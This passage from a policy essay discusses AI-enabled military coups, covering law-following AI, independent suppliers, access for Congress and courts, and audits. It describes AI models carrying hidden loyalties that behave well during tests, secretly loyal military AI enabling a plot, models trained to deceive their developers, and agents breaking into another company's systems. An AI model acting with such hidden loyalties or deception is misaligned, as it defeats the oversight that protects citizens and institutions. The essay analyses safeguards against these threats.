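Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades because organizations have to redesign their work around a new technology. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. Organizations are also especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the public will have time to notice an automated army and make rules for it.

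But their essay explicitly leaves out military AI, and armies adopt weapons much faster when they are losing soldiers. Within three years of Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine was making more than two million drones a year, though people still piloted most of them. A coup also does not require automating the whole military. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a coup by machines is close, but it protects the country only until adoption is complete.

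#### Almost everyone would lose

Most members of Congress, generals and business leaders would lose power in a coup, so they have good reason to unite against one. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar accepts that this is a serious objection but explains why they might still fail. Events could move faster than institutions that evolved to work at human speed. People might mistake a permanent shift in power for ordinary corruption, or a war or mass unemployment might distract them. The winners could also make many potential opponents rich. All this fits Singh's theory that a majority can lose because its members don't know in time that they are a majority.

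### Law-following AI and who interprets the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes AI agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users order them to. It argues that the government in particular should not deploy agents that lack this restraint. In the example of the ten units, a machine that always refused illegal orders could take the boldest commander's role. Because its refusal would be predictable, human officers could also count on it when deciding what to do themselves.

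The difficulty is deciding what the law requires. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three approaches and a danger in each. An AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but that person might have hidden intentions. It could predict how a court or committee would rule, but then the judges could stage a coup by issuing an absurd ruling that human soldiers would have ignored. Or it could interpret the text itself, but then it might act on a loophole that nobody had anticipated. Davidson sensibly suggests having it predict what the Supreme Court would decide if the justices were acting in good faith, though someone would still have to define good faith.

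Even in an ordinary case, such as the Los Angeles deployment, it can be hard to tell whether an order is legal. Breyer ruled the order illegal in June 2025, an appeals court let it stand a week later, and the same appeals judges rejected it in October 2026. A machine that correctly predicted the final result would have refused in June 2025 to do what the appeals court had just allowed. An army that overrules judges because it expects them to change their minds is dangerous, even when its prediction is right. Having machines follow the latest court ruling in force would be safer.

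But on the first night of a coup, no judge will have ruled yet. If machines trusted the Justice Department's lawyers instead, a president could get a memorandum approving his orders, as presidents have for surveillance and bombing. Human soldiers face the same difficulty. It is also unsafe for machines to do nothing when they are unsure. Davidson argues that a plot could succeed if 10 percent of military AI were secretly loyal to the plot's leader and the other 90 percent stood aside.

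A few specific prohibitions would leave less to interpret. Military AI could be built to refuse to detain members of Congress, enter a courthouse against a judge's orders or seize ballots, whatever legal justification came with the order. *AI-Enabled Coups* tentatively suggests a broader rule that autonomous weapons never fire on the country's own citizens at home. Human soldiers would then have to put down any real insurrection, so a president would still need their consent. This looks like the most useful of the proposed rules, since Congress could write it into the Posse Comitatus Act and make it apply even when a president invokes the Insurrection Act. Without such a change, an automated army that follows the law would carry out any deployment the Insurrection Act permits, however unwise.

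An automated military could also be too obedient to the law. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the American Revolution was illegal, and asked whether machines loyal to the law would stop part of a country from breaking away even when that would be healthy. Davidson replied that an automated military would have some built-in response if, for example, California tried to secede illegally with the support of most of the country. He agreed that a simple rule might preserve too much of the present order. Machines that only refuse to commit illegal acts pose less of this danger than machines that enforce every law, because they leave people free to disobey a bad government.

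### Suppliers, shared access and audits

#### Several independent suppliers

If one company's AI ran every military system, a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect all of them. Davidson suggests using models from at least two companies that check each other. For example, one model might control a robot while another could shut it down. This works only if the models come from different developers, because two contractors that build their products with the same developer's AI could share a flaw.

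Using several suppliers protects the government from a disloyal company much better than it protects the country from a disloyal president. The Pentagon now wants every AI contract to permit "any lawful use", so it could give all its suppliers the same instructions. To restrain a president, Congress would have to divide command as well. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that different officers control separate groups of machines, or that several people approve any order to a large group, possibly with a court able to veto the order. Officers would add little protection if the president could replace them at will, so Congress would also need to decide who may remove them.

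#### Access for Congress and the courts

Hadshar wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have frontier AI too, so that access is not limited to the executive branch. Congress could use it to search for weaknesses in a military program or to examine thousands of pages of contracts before a vote. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends including representatives of all the major parties. For dangerous abilities such as hacking, it recommends giving access only to trusted bodies and having several of them monitor how it is used.

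Even with equal access to an AI model, Congress and the courts would be weaker than the executive, because a committee that can analyze a deployment in minutes still has to persuade a majority to act, and a judge still depends on the executive to carry out an order. Shared access mainly helps people learn of a plot sooner, which matters most before a leader controls enough machines to ignore them. It would do little good if nobody had checked whether the system Congress relied on would serve someone else's interests.

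#### Audits

Auditors could examine a model's training data and inner workings as well as its answers, since a disloyal model might behave well during tests. *AI-Enabled Coups* also calls for logs of how senior executives use the most capable systems, because these executives are best placed to misuse them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI chose which days the outside reviewers would examine. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty could not accept that limit, because the model might have been altered long before those days.

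Davidson gives one reason to think even imperfect audits would deter people from building hidden loyalties into AI models. A company that did so would have to worry that someone with a better test might find the loyalty years later, if a copy of the model still existed. It would also have to be sure that a model trained to deceive others was not deceiving the company. Laws requiring developers to keep old models and training records would increase the risk of later discovery at modest cost.

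Hadshar warns that some safeguards may only change who is likely to seize power. Strict audits would make it harder for a company to build hidden loyalties into AI systems, but a president who openly demanded loyalty would have nothing to hide. Putting all AI development under government control would also restrain company executives, but it would give the president much more power.

#### Could a leader remove the safeguards?

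*AI-Enabled Coups* concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that safeguards can prevent that opportunity. The paper also argues that a government cannot change a supplier's contract terms on its own. However, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government can turn to other suppliers.

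Limits written into law would be harder to escape. Congress could require independent inspectors to test armed autonomous units before it funds them each year, and it could refuse to pay for any that one person controls. It would have to do this while the armed forces still consisted mainly of people, since a president who already controlled an automated force might ignore a vote to stop paying for it.
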